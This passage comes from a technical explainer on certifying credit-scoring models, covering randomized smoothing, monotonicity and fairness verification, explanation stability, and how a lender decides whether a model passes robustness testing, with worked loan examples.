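*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) builds the guarantee into the network's design. It adds two simple models that calculate lower and upper limits for the network's internal values, and clips those values to stay between them. A solver then needs to examine only the two simple models and the final layer, however large the rest of the network is. During training, the solver searches for pairs of inputs that violate the property, and training adjusts the weights to remove each violation. If the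 solver finds that none remains, the property holds for all inputs. The limits can be stricter than necessary, because the solver considers every value between them, including some the network may never produce. The paper tests robustness on handwritten digits and fairness on data about crime and law students, but uses no loan data.

### Decision trees

Some of the same ideas apply to decision trees. A single tree is easy to verify because the verifier can follow every branch that an application could take after a permitted change and check the decision at each endpoint.

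An ensemble adds up the results of many trees, and the worst endpoints of different trees may be incompatible. Suppose an applicant reports $60,000 and the budget is $5,000. One tree adds 0.3 if income is at least $58,000 and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. Another adds 0.2 if income is below $62,000 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise, as a tree fitted to noisy data might. Taking the worst result from each tree gives −0.3, but no income is both below $58,000 and at least $62,000. Checking the three possible ranges separately gives the true scores:

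| Income | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 to below $58,000 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $58,000 to below $62,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $62,000 to $65,000 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The lowest total is 0.1, which is above the cut-off of 0, so no permitted change can reverse the approval. With hundreds of trees and many fields, the number of combinations can again grow exponentially. A mixed-integer solver can handle them with one switch for each threshold within the budget. Thresholds outside the budget need no switch, so a small budget keeps the problem small, as it does for a ReLU network.

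## Guarantees obtained by adding random noise

An exact proof requires analyzing a network's units, which is infeasible for a model as large as Nubank's nuFormer. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's decisions. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an application, takes the majority decision, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the application can change before that decision could flip. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the formula that most later work uses.

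### From a majority to a radius

The model that the lender already has is the base model. The majority vote over its noisy copies is a new model, the smoothed one. To certify one application, the lender:

1. Chooses a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each scaled field.
2. Adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to about 100 copies and notes the more common decision.
3. Makes n fresh noisy copies and counts how many get that decision.
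4. Calculates from the count a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets that decision.
5. Returns the decision and a radius if p is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

The radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ(1.5) is 0.933, Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5.

To derive the formula, suppose that the base model approves noisy copies with probability at least p, and that someone shifts the application by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Nothing else is known about the base model, so the proof assumes the arrangement of refusals that costs the most approvals. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with every refusal on the far side. A share p of the original cloud lies on the near side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the application. The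 shift uses up d of that distance:

```
probability of approval after the shift ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

this exceeds 1/2 whenever d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Near applicant A, the small network is a weighted sum, so its decision boundary is flat and the formula gives the exact safe radius under the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.05, the score has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √5 = 0.112. A is 0.20 above the cut-off, which is 1.79 standard deviations, so the network approves 96.3 per cent of noisy copies and the radius is 0.05 × 1.79 = 0.089. Estimating the approval rate by sampling makes the certified radius slightly smaller. If the network approves 963 of 1,000 copies, the lower bound on the approval rate at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.941, which gives a radius of 0.078.

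When all n copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100 copies that is 0.933, because a model with a lower probability would produce 100 agreeing copies less than once in a thousand attempts. With σ = 0.25:

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
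| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 | 0.95 |

A thousand times more computation makes the radius about two and a half times as large. Raising σ also enlarges the radius and takes less computation, but it makes applicants harder to tell apart. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy fell from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 44 per cent at σ = 1, even though they had trained the base networks on noisy images.

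The radius is a straight-line distance, but a lender's specification usually gives each field its own budget. The lender can set the noise on each field equal to that field's budget. If six numerical fields can all move to their limits at once, the farthest permitted application is √6 ≈ 2.45 budgets away. When 1,000 copies all agree, the certified radius is 2.46 budgets, which is just enough to cover it. With 50 fields the distance is 7.1 budgets, and the noise on each field would have to be almost three times its budget.

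### What the 99.9 per cent refers to

The 99.9 per cent confidence level refers to the random sampling of noise. If the lender repeated the procedure on one application with fresh noise each time, at most one run in a thousand would return a radius that is too large. A correct certificate covers every change within the radius, not just 99.9 per cent of them, but it does not show that the decision is right.

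The error allowance also applies to each application separately. Over 100,000 applications, the procedure may issue up to 100 false certificates on average. To be 99.9 per cent sure that all the certificates are valid, the lender must limit the chance of error to one in 100 million for each application, which lowers the radius for 1,000 agreeing copies from 0.62 to 0.52. Rerunning uncertified cases until they pass increases the risk of a false certificate, because the allowance applies again to each attempt.

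### Why loan records fit badly

On the small network's scale, noise of 0.25 corresponds to $25,000 of income. About 12 per cent of the noisy copies of an applicant who earns $30,000 would have a negative income. Others would have a fractional number of open accounts, such as 7.4, or an instalment that does not match the loan.

The lender can easily fix some of these problems by rounding the number of accounts and recalculating the instalment after adding the noise. These steps count as part of the base model, so the formula still holds. Frozen fields get no noise, so the certificate covers only changes to the other fields.

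Categorical inputs are harder to certify than numerical ones, because Gaussian noise would turn a car loan into a mixture of purposes. If the lender adds noise to the numbers alone, the certificate does not cover an applicant who also switches the loan purpose. Separate certificates for numbers and categories do not cover changes to both at once. Suppose there are two loan purposes, the noise swaps the purpose in 20 per cent of copies, and the base model approves 90 per cent of the noisy copies. A switch of purpose can lower that share to 60 per cent at worst, and a numerical shift of one σ to 61 per cent. Either change alone leaves a majority for approval, but both together can lower the share to 32 per cent.

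*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) calculates this joint worst case. The method ranks every possible noisy record by how much more likely it is to come from the altered application than from the original. It then assumes that the base model approves the records lowest in this ranking first, until it reaches the share of approvals actually observed. With categories alone, many records tie, which complicates the calculation. Noise on the numbers breaks the ties, so the calculation only requires finding one threshold for each permitted change of category.

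Delattre and colleagues tested the method on the Adult Census data, with numerical fields measured in standard deviations. When no category could change, certified accuracy was above 30 per cent at a radius of 1.9. When two categories could change, no certificate extended beyond a radius of 0.75. They call this a sanity check. Their model was linear, so the result is weak evidence of what a neural network for credit decisions would achieve.

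More detailed figures exist for a simpler kind of model. A decision stump asks one question about one field, such as whether income exceeds $55,000, and an ensemble averages many stumps. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, use the fact that noise in one field affects only that field's stumps. They can therefore calculate the distribution of the total exactly, without drawing any samples. They add no noise to categories and instead subtract the worst effect that the permitted number of category changes could have. On a public credit dataset with seven categorical fields, the certified accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was:

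| Categories that may change | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |

Changing one category lowered the scores more than a numerical change of 1.0. A model that gave every applicant the same answer would score 50 per cent in every cell, and only the top row and the first cell below it exceed that.

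### Discarding impossible copies

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding noisy copies that break the rules and counting votes among the rest can produce false certificates. The formula requires the probability that a noisy copy is both valid and approved. If nine copies in ten are invalid and the model approves 90 per cent of the valid ones, that probability is 0.09, but counting votes only among the valid copies gives 0.9. The share of valid copies also changes as the application changes, and the formula does not account for this.

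The shortcut is safe if the valid records form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two valid records is also valid. Limits such as "income is at least zero" and "open accounts are at most total accounts" have this property. Whole numbers do not, and neither does the instalment formula when the interest rate can vary. For those, the lender can repair each copy instead of discarding it, or keep the discarded copies in the total:

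```
radius = σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(share valid and approved) − Φ⁻¹(share valid and refused) )
```

Suppose half the copies are invalid and the model approves 90 per cent of the others. If σ = 0.25 and we ignore sampling error, the shortcut gives a radius of 0.32. The correct formula uses shares of 0.45 and 0.05 and gives a radius of 0.19.

Khilji and colleagues compared the two methods on a published image classifier that counts only the copies on which it is more than 90 per cent confident. At a radius of 0.5, the shortcut appeared to certify 60.1 per cent of the images, while the valid method certified 32.0 per cent. They also searched around 128 chosen images and confirmed 12 label changes inside the claimed radius. Smoothing without a filter certified 39.2 per cent, more than the valid method did with one, so the filter gave no benefit. They have not tested loan data, but a lender whose vendor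 reports smoothed certificates should ask how the vendor treated the invalid copies.

### Which model the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, and the base model can give a different decision. For an applicant with an income of $22,000 and utilisation of 30 per cent, the small network gives a score of 0.02 and approves. Because this applicant is in a narrow corner of the approval region, the network approves only about 42 per cent of the noisy copies at σ = 0.25, so the smoothed model refuses. A lender that smooths its model only for testing and keeps the base model in service therefore has no certificate for the decisions it makes.

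Even a lender that deploys the smoothed model runs only an approximation of it. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, point out that the certificate covers an ideal model with unlimited random draws, while the deployed model takes a finite sample and can answer differently from one run to the next. If the ideal model would approve an applicant by 51 per cent to 49, a vote over 1,000 noisy copies of the application refuses about one time in four, which would be hard to justify to the applicant.

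Abstention deals with most of these cases. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues answers only if the majority is unlikely to be due to chance, which at 99.9 per cent confidence means at least 67 of 100 noisy copies must agree. On ImageNet, the abstention rate fell from 12 per cent of images with 100 copies to 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. A lender can refer applications to staff when the model abstains, as it would for those in a band around the cut-off. This works less well for card payments, which need an immediate answer. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can force abstentions by altering inputs so that the vote is nearly even. A fraud ring could use this to overload the review queue.

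### Whether a fixed seed keeps the guarantee

A lender can make the answers repeatable by fixing the seed of the random number generator, so that every application gets the same batch of noise. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, reuse one batch to save time. Each certificate remains valid at its stated confidence, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky batch can make many certificates wrong at once.

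Those certificates still apply only to the ideal model. On an altered application where the ideal vote is 50.1 per cent for approval, the fixed batch may produce a majority for refusal. Someone who knows the batch can search for such an application, and the 99.9 per cent does not cover a search made after the batch is drawn. A fixed seed therefore makes the answers consistent but does not by itself extend the guarantee to the model in service.

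The lender can close this gap with a margin, by certifying only changes that leave the ideal vote at 60 per cent or more. For 1,000 agreeing copies, this reduces the radius from 0.62 to 0.55. The chance that a separate fixed batch of 1,000 gets the majority wrong on a given altered application is then about one in 10 billion. If income can move by up to $5,000 in whole dollars and utilisation by up to six whole points, there are 130,013 versions of the application, and the chance that the batch fails on any of them is still below one in 10,000. Extra fields multiply the number of versions, but the number of draws needed grows only roughly in proportion to the number of fields.

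The argument assumes that nobody picked the random seed because of the results it produces. The lender should draw the seed after freezing the model, record it and keep it secret. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks by someone who controls the random number generator and can alter the noise itself.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can also be exploited to produce false certificates. Voráček and Hein built a model for which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although a point only 0.82 away got the opposite answer. The model used the last digits of a number to detect whether it could be a noisy copy of a particular input. They warn that a company could use this to fake certificates on a test set it already knows. To prevent this, they draw the noisy values directly from a fixed grid, which adds almost no overhead when the inputs are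 already rounded, as dollar amounts usually are. On ordinary image models, the corrected procedure gave nearly the same results as the standard one.

### Estimating how often random errors flip a decision

A lender worried about typing errors may not need a worst-case guarantee. It can instead estimate the share of realistic errors that would leave the decision unchanged. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) calls this share probabilistic robustness and distinguishes it from smoothing, which also uses random noise but certifies a radius within which the decision does not change.

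The estimate applies to the base model, so the lender can keep using that model unchanged. If errors in both fields have a standard deviation of 0.05, they flip A's approval 3.7 per cent of the time and B's refusal 18.6 per cent of the time, an average of 11 per cent. When errors rarely flip a decision, the lender reports an upper bound. If 3,000 random errors cause no flip, the true flip rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

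Much rarer failures would take too many random draws to observe directly. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) instead estimates their rate in stages. It estimates how often the score falls part of the way to the cut-off, then how often scores that have fallen that far fall further, and multiplies the results. For example, six stages with a probability of one in ten each give a failure rate of one in a million.

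The figure is only as good as the lender's assumptions about the errors. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, scale the noise to each field's standard deviation, round whole numbers, leave categories unchanged and vary the share of values disturbed. This method is practical for tabular data, but they tested it on medical data and handwritten digits, and their result bounds the model's prediction error under noise, not the share of decisions that flip. A lender could do better by applying the discrepancies it has found between stated figures and documents, which include one-sided errors and wrongly chosen categories.

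Zhao associates this kind of estimate with safety and reliability, and worst-case robustness with security. Article 15 makes the same distinction between errors, in paragraph 4, and attacks, in paragraph 5. A measured flip rate is suitable evidence for paragraph 4 but poor evidence for paragraph 5. It resembles the failure share in the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods. In the hundred-input example from the first section, independent errors would cause the applicant with a score of 0.4 to be refused in fewer than one in a quadrillion cases, but an attacker with the same budget can always cause a refusal.

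*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a quick test that accepts most cases without the full smoothing procedure. The method limits how often the test will accept a fragile case among future inputs, but only while future applications resemble past ones. The lender gives up the guarantee for each applicant in return for less computation.

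## Checking monotonicity, equal treatment and stable explanations

A fifth applicant, E, earns $20,000 and has drawn 80 per cent of the card limit. The small network gives E a score of −0.6, and the lender refuses the loan. That refusal withstands changes of up to 0.33 in each field, so it would pass any robustness check a lender is likely to set. But if E's income rises to $30,000, the score falls further, to −0.7.

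Robustness limits how far a score or decision may move, and says nothing about the direction. Francobaldi and colleagues write robustness, monotonicity and fairness in one form, as a rule about pairs of applications:

| Property | How the two applications may differ | What must hold for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | every field, by a small amount | they differ by at most a set amount |
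| Monotonicity | chosen fields are higher in the second, the rest are equal | the second is at least as high |
| Fairness | protected fields take any value, the rest are equal | they differ by at most a set amount |

### Where more income lowers the score

The effect of income on the score depends on which of the two ReLU units are on:

| h1 | h2 | Change in score per unit of income |
|---|---|---|
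| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 2 |
| on | on | 1 |
| off | on | −1 |

The last row applies wherever utilisation is above both 2x and 0.5 − x. With income on the horizontal axis and utilisation on the vertical axis, this region has corners at (0, 0.5), (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.167, 0.333), and it covers about 21 per cent of all possible inputs. At 80 per cent utilisation, an applicant with no income scores −0.4, and an applicant with any income needs $80,000 to match that score.

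Everyone in this region scores below −0.1, so the lender, whose cut-off is 0, refuses them all. No rise in income turns an approval into a refusal, so the decision is monotonic in income even though the score is not. The fault still matters if the lender uses the score to set interest rates, choose refused applicants for a second review or explain the refusal. The specification should therefore state whether the score or only the decision must be monotonic.

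Utilisation has no such fault, because the product of the weights along each path from utilisation to the score is −1, through both h1 and h2. Raising utilisation can therefore never raise the score. For income, the products are 2 and −1. Mixed signs don't establish whether the score is monotonic in income, so the lender has to calculate the answer.

### Finding a violation or proving that there is none

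*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) defines a network as individually monotonic at an applicant if lowering the values of one or more chosen fields, with all other fields unchanged, never raises the applicant's score. The network is globally monotonic if this holds for every possible applicant.

To check E, a solver looks for the highest score that a poorer but otherwise identical applicant could get:

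```
maximise score(x′, 0.80)  for x′ from 0 to 0.20
```

The solver finds a maximum score of −0.4, at an income of zero. This is higher than E's score of −0.6, so it is a violation. If the maximum had equalled E's score, it would have proved that no violation exists for E.

When several fields should be monotonic, the solver has to vary them together. In COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending, Liu and colleagues found a person whose score from a trained network moved in the right direction when any one of four fields changed alone, but in the wrong direction under a combined change.

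For the global check, the solver minimises the slope over all inputs:

```
minimise 2·a1 − a2

a1 = 1 if 2x − y ≥ 0, otherwise 0
a2 = 1 if x + y − 0.5 ≥ 0, otherwise 0
x and y from 0 to 1
```

The switches a1 and a2 fit into a mixed-integer program just as they do in a robustness proof. Here the minimum slope is −1, and the solver also returns an applicant for whom the slope takes that value. A minimum of zero or more would prove the network monotonic everywhere. The solver can stop once it has shown that the slope cannot fall below zero, even if it has not found the exact minimum.

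In the worst case, this check is as hard as interval verification, the kind of question that a robustness proof answers. Wurm proves this by turning a logic puzzle into a small network g with outputs between 0 and 1. This network outputs 0 everywhere if the puzzle has no solution, and reaches 1 somewhere if it has one. Then one more input, t, and one more unit are added:

```
output = max(0, g − t)
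```

If g reaches 1 for some input, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the network is not monotonic in t. If g is always 0, the output never changes, so the network is monotonic. A fast way to check monotonicity would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. Wurm notes that the result for ReLU networks was already known and proves that checking whether a decision depends on a protected attribute is just as hard. For networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, both checks are at least as hard.

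Proving global monotonicity can take longer than proving robustness, even though the two are equally hard in the worst case. A global monotonicity proof covers every possible applicant, so nearly every unit can switch, whereas few can within the small budget of a robustness proof. Liu and colleagues still needed less than four seconds on a 48-core machine for a network with 100 units in its first layer. In deeper networks, the slope depends on products of the switches in successive layers, and they expect that current solvers could not finish within an hour on three hidden layers of 20 units each. They therefore check the layers two at a time. If every pair is monotonic, so is the whole network, but the method can reject a network that is monotonic overall.

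### Training until the proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues combine this check with training:

1. Train the network with a penalty for slopes of the wrong sign, measured at 1,024 random inputs that change at every step.
2. Run the solver to find the lowest slope, or a lower bound on it.
3. If the result is negative, multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again.
4. Stop when the result is zero or more.

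The penalty averages the squared wrong-way slope over random points, counting zero where the slope is not in the wrong direction. For the small network it would be about 0.21, because the slope is −1 over 21 per cent of the inputs. If the faulty region covered only a millionth of the inputs, the random points would usually miss it, so the final check uses the solver.

Other designs are monotonic by construction and need no solver:

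| Design | Source of the guarantee | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | a rise in the field can only raise each later unit | an extra dollar can matter more at high incomes, never less |
| Min-max network | takes minimums, then maximums, of rising weighted sums | flexible in theory, weaker in practice |
| Deep lattice network | interpolates between grid values that never fall | needs many parameters |

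Liu and colleagues compared all of these on LendingClub loans. They used 28 fields and required the predicted risk of default to respond in the right direction to five of them: income, credit score, length of employment, debt-to-income ratio and past bankruptcies. On 70,212 test loans the results were:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and certified network | 8,502 | 65.2% |
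| Non-negative weights | 8,502 | 65.1% |
| Deep lattice network | 29,949 | 65.1% |
| Min-max network | 29,000 | 64.9% |
| Monotonic XGBoost | n/a | 63.7% |

The four networks are within 0.3 percentage points of one another, so on this data a bank could use non-negative weights and skip the solver with almost no loss of accuracy. The certified method allows more varied networks, though. In four networks that Liu and colleagues examined, between 28 and 43 per cent of the paths had the wrong sign, although each network as a whole was monotonic. The study includes no unconstrained network, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity.

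### The cost in accuracy, and patterns in the data

Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, make that comparison. Their model gives each field its own small network and adds up the results, so the modeller can plot the effect of each field as a curve and check that it never turns the wrong way. The price is that fields cannot interact. They tested it on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders and on Give Me Some Credit, a public set of 120,969 borrowers. The AUC scores were:

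| Model | Taiwan | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.736 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary network | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Additive network | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Monotonic additive network | 0.792 | 0.800 |

Requiring monotonicity did not reduce performance here, but the ordinary network had only one hidden layer of two units, so it had little flexibility to lose. Chen and Ye check the slopes only at evenly spaced points, which does not prove monotonicity, but a lender could easily prove it because each curve has only one input.

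An unconstrained network can violate monotonicity because its training data do. In the Taiwanese data, the default rate rises with the number of months a cardholder is behind, up to three, and then falls at four. The additive network learned a similar pattern and lowered its estimate of risk for people more than two months late. Chen and Ye suggest that debt collectors had already pursued the worst accounts, or that the sample left out people with earlier defaults. The data cannot confirm either explanation. A lender that imposes monotonicity overrides a pattern in its own data, so it needs a reason to believe that the pattern is an artefact.

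With the constraint added, the curve was almost flat beyond two months. Monotonicity allows this because it forbids only movement in the wrong direction. A network that did not use income at all would also pass. A lender that wants a real fall in debt to count in the applicant's favour has to require a minimum slope above zero.

Chen and Ye also define monotonicity between two fields. If a borrower has equal numbers of short and long delays, one more long delay should hurt at least as much as one more short delay. On Give Me Some Credit, the unconstrained additive network broke this rule, even though each field passed when checked on its own. The network penalised payments 30 to 59 days late more heavily than those 60 to 89 days late, so a borrower already 30 days late could gain by waiting until day 60 to pay.

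### Changing only the protected attribute

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people alike. As a perturbation question, it reverses the mask used for attack tests. There the lender freezes gender, because no applicant can gain by editing it. Here the lender changes gender and freezes everything else:

```
decision(x′) = decision(x)
whenever x′ and x differ only in the protected attribute
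```

A looser definition of "similar" also lets numerical fields differ slightly. Either version can cover chosen customers or every possible one.

Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, check every possible customer by placing two copies of the network side by side, feeding them a pair of similar people and asking a standard verifier whether the decisions can differ. They split the inputs into one partition for each combination of categories and count the partitions in which the verifier finds no such pair. To train fairer networks, they add a calculated upper limit on the gap between the two copies to the training loss. On German Credit the results were:

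| What may differ | Training | Accuracy | Partitions proved fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute only | ordinary | 75.30% | 14.81% |
| Protected attribute only | fair | 72.66% | 92.59% |
| Small numerical differences too | ordinary | 75.30% | 8.64% |
| Small numerical differences too | fair | 73.00% | 95.06% |

These percentages are shares of partitions, not of customers. A single rare violation fails a whole partition, and a partition that contains no real customers counts as much as one that contains many. The loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks, because fair training removed roughly half of the network's advantage over approving everyone. A bank that did that would be right about 70 per cent of the time, since seven in ten people in German Credit are good risks.

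The condition in the last row can prevent the loan amount and the other numerical fields from influencing any decision within a partition. If customers whose loan amounts differ by one small step always get the same decision, then so do customers two steps apart, and even customers a hundred steps apart, provided the steps are small enough to link up in this way. This is the cut-off objection to global robustness in another form. A lender that wants a global proof should change only the protected attribute, and allow small numerical differences only around actual customers or outside a band near the cut-off.

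Checking only around actual customers can miss violations elsewhere. When numerical fields could differ by 0.03, one of Khedr and Shoukry's networks for the Adult Census data was provably fair around every person tested, but in only 66 per cent of the partitions. Some of the remaining violations may involve combinations of values that no real person has.

### Repairing an unfair network

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network and repair it in about 18 seconds on average. Their method takes 100 customers and calculates bounds on the network's internal values for everyone similar to each of them. It first adjusts the earlier layers to narrow those bounds. Then a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest change to the last layer that guarantees one decision for each customer and everyone similar. On German Credit, with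 gender as the protected attribute, the shares of people for whom a change of gender could flip the decision were:

| People checked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 used for the repair | 3.00% | 0% |
| All 1,000 in the dataset | 2.60% | 0% |
| 100,000 random profiles | 7.43% | 0% |

Only the result in the first row is guaranteed. The other rows are measurements, and the measured values did not reach zero on other data. In the Bank Marketing data, with age as the protected attribute, 0.29 per cent of customers still got a different decision after the repair, down from 1.12 per cent. On German Credit, the repair still holds when the credit amount may also differ slightly. A simpler remedy, retraining on copies of the records with the gender switched, raised the share of unfair cases among the 100 from 3 to 7 per cent.

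Accuracy on German Credit fell from 72.67 to 69.67 per cent, which means nine more errors among 300 test customers. A bank would get about the same accuracy by approving everyone, and a model that approves everyone is perfectly fair by this definition. Ma and colleagues do not report how many customers the repaired network approves, so its perfect score may partly reflect that it hardly distinguishes between them. Khedr and Shoukry publish approval rates to rule this out. Their network approved 79 per cent of German Credit customers before it was trained for fairness against gender-type differences and 83 per cent after.

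### Proxies survive the test

A network that never receives the applicant's gender passes the flip test automatically, because there is nothing to flip. It may still treat men and women differently. Khedr and Shoukry warn that dropping a protected attribute does not remove discrimination, because other fields, called proxies, can often predict that attribute.

The small network has no gender input. Suppose that male and female applicants all earn $55,000 and repay equally often, but the men typically use 40 per cent of their card limits and the women 50 per cent, perhaps because banks gave the women lower limits. The typical man scores 0.15 and gets the loan, while the typical woman scores −0.05 and does not. A proof that gender never changes the network's decision would be correct, but it would not reveal this difference in outcomes.

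A stricter test would change utilisation along with gender, but the lender would have to estimate how a woman's utilisation would differ if she were a man, and the proof would depend on the accuracy of that estimate. Comparing approval and repayment rates between the groups doesn't require this estimate, but it gives no guarantee for any individual. The flip test remains useful for a network that receives a protected attribute, or a field such as age that the law lets lenders use in limited ways.

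### The duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and does not accept "failed to reach the qualifying score" as a reason. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, but one it mentions is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. According to Chen and Ye, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022 that the duty also covers decisions by machine-learning models. Because the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, it would remain even if that statement were withdrawn.

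European law gives people several overlapping rights to an explanation of automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a formula, and suggested that it could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, lets consumers ask for a clear explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. Its rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, where other EU law does not already provide one. This right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so it may have little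 effect before December 2027.

None of these rules requires explanations to be stable. But if two nearly identical applicants get different reasons, at least one may be following bad advice, and the lender will struggle to show that either set of reasons is accurate.

### When the decision is stable and the reason is not

A common way to explain a score is to report the fields with the largest gradients. Applicant F earns $17,000 and uses 33 per cent of the card limit. The refusal withstands any change of 0.02 in each field, but the explanation does not:

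| Income | Utilisation | Score | Gradient | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | 31% | −0.05 | (2, −1) | mainly low income |
| $19,000 | 34% | −0.09 | (1, −2) | mainly high utilisation |
| $16,000 | 35% | −0.11 | (−1, −1) | high utilisation and high income |
| $15,000 | 32% | −0.10 | (0, 0) | none |

The third row shows the monotonicity fault again. If a network is monotonic in income, a customer could never be told that earning more had counted against them.

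*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) calculates how far an explanation can move. The method carries interval bounds forward through the network and then backward through the gradient calculation, which takes about as long as running the network four times. This gives a range for each field's gradient over the whole budget. For F, the range is −1 to 2 for income and −2 to 0 for utilisation, so income could count for or against the customer. For A at a budget of 0.05, the gradient is exactly (1, −2) throughout. The paper also adds the width of these ranges to the training loss, which pushes the network towards being linear around each customer.

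Wicker and colleagues tested the method on German Credit with networks of two 256-unit layers and report no loss of accuracy. The simulated attacker alters an application slightly so that gender appears among the five fields with the largest gradients, which would make the lender look biased. A certificate proves that no permitted change can do this. Networks trained in other ways often resisted the attack on this data, but only training on the gradient ranges produced any certificates.

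In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately biased the networks by giving good labels to a share of the majority group and bad labels to the same share of the minority. The gradients of the certified networks revealed the bias more clearly than those of the other networks. The researchers warn that examining gradients can supplement a fairness evaluation but not replace one.

### What a certified gradient tells a refused customer

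The German Credit certificate guarantees that gender stays out of the top five fields, but it does not guarantee the order of the other fields. The four reasons in a refusal letter could therefore still change with a small error in the application. A lender could use the same gradient ranges to check that the smallest possible absolute gradient of each reported field exceeds the largest possible absolute gradient of every field left out, which would be more relevant.

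An explanation based on the gradient may give the wrong reason even when the gradient is perfectly stable, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, not why this applicant scored worse than others. Applicant G earns $25,000, uses 35 per cent of the card limit and scores −0.05. The gradient is exactly (1, −2) for every change of up to 0.02 in each field, so an explanation based on it would always put utilisation first. Suppose the average applicant resembles A, with an income of $60,000 and utilisation of 40 per cent. Compared with that average, G's lower utilisation adds 0.10 to the score and G's lower income subtracts 0.35, so income is the principal reason under the comparison in the US commentary.

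The gradient does better on the EU court's question for G, correctly showing that G would get the loan with $5,000 more income or 2.5 percentage points less utilisation. For E, it fails on this question too. E's gradient is (−1, −1), which suggests that earning less would help as much as owing less. In fact E would have to cut utilisation from 80 to 30 per cent, and no income up to $100,000 would be enough on its own. A lender can find the required changes by searching for the nearest approved application with the tools testers use to look for attacks.

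## Deciding whether a model passes and keeping the result valid

Suppose a lender tests a small ReLU credit network on 1,000 past borrowers. It knows whether each of them repaid, and it kept their records out of training. The specification sets a pass mark of 70 per cent robust accuracy. The model decides 820 cases correctly. Attacks flip 90 of these decisions, a verifier proves 640, and 90 remain undecided:

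```
certified accuracy =  640 / 1,000        = 64%
upper limit        = (820 − 90) / 1,000  = 73%
```

Robust accuracy on this sample lies between the two figures, so it is not yet clear whether the model meets the pass mark. The lender then gives an exact verifier more time on the undecided cases. The verifier proves the model robust on 70 of them and finds counterexamples for the other 20. Robust accuracy is therefore 710 out of 1,000, or 71 per cent.

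### Whether 71 per cent is enough

The figure is exact for these 1,000 people, but it is only an estimate for the population they come from. The usual 95 per cent interval is:

```
0.71 ± 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,000) = 0.71 ± 0.028
```

The interval runs from about 68 to 74 per cent. A model whose true robust accuracy is 69 per cent would score 71 per cent or more about one time in eleven. More computing time cannot narrow the interval, because the uncertainty now comes from the choice of borrowers.

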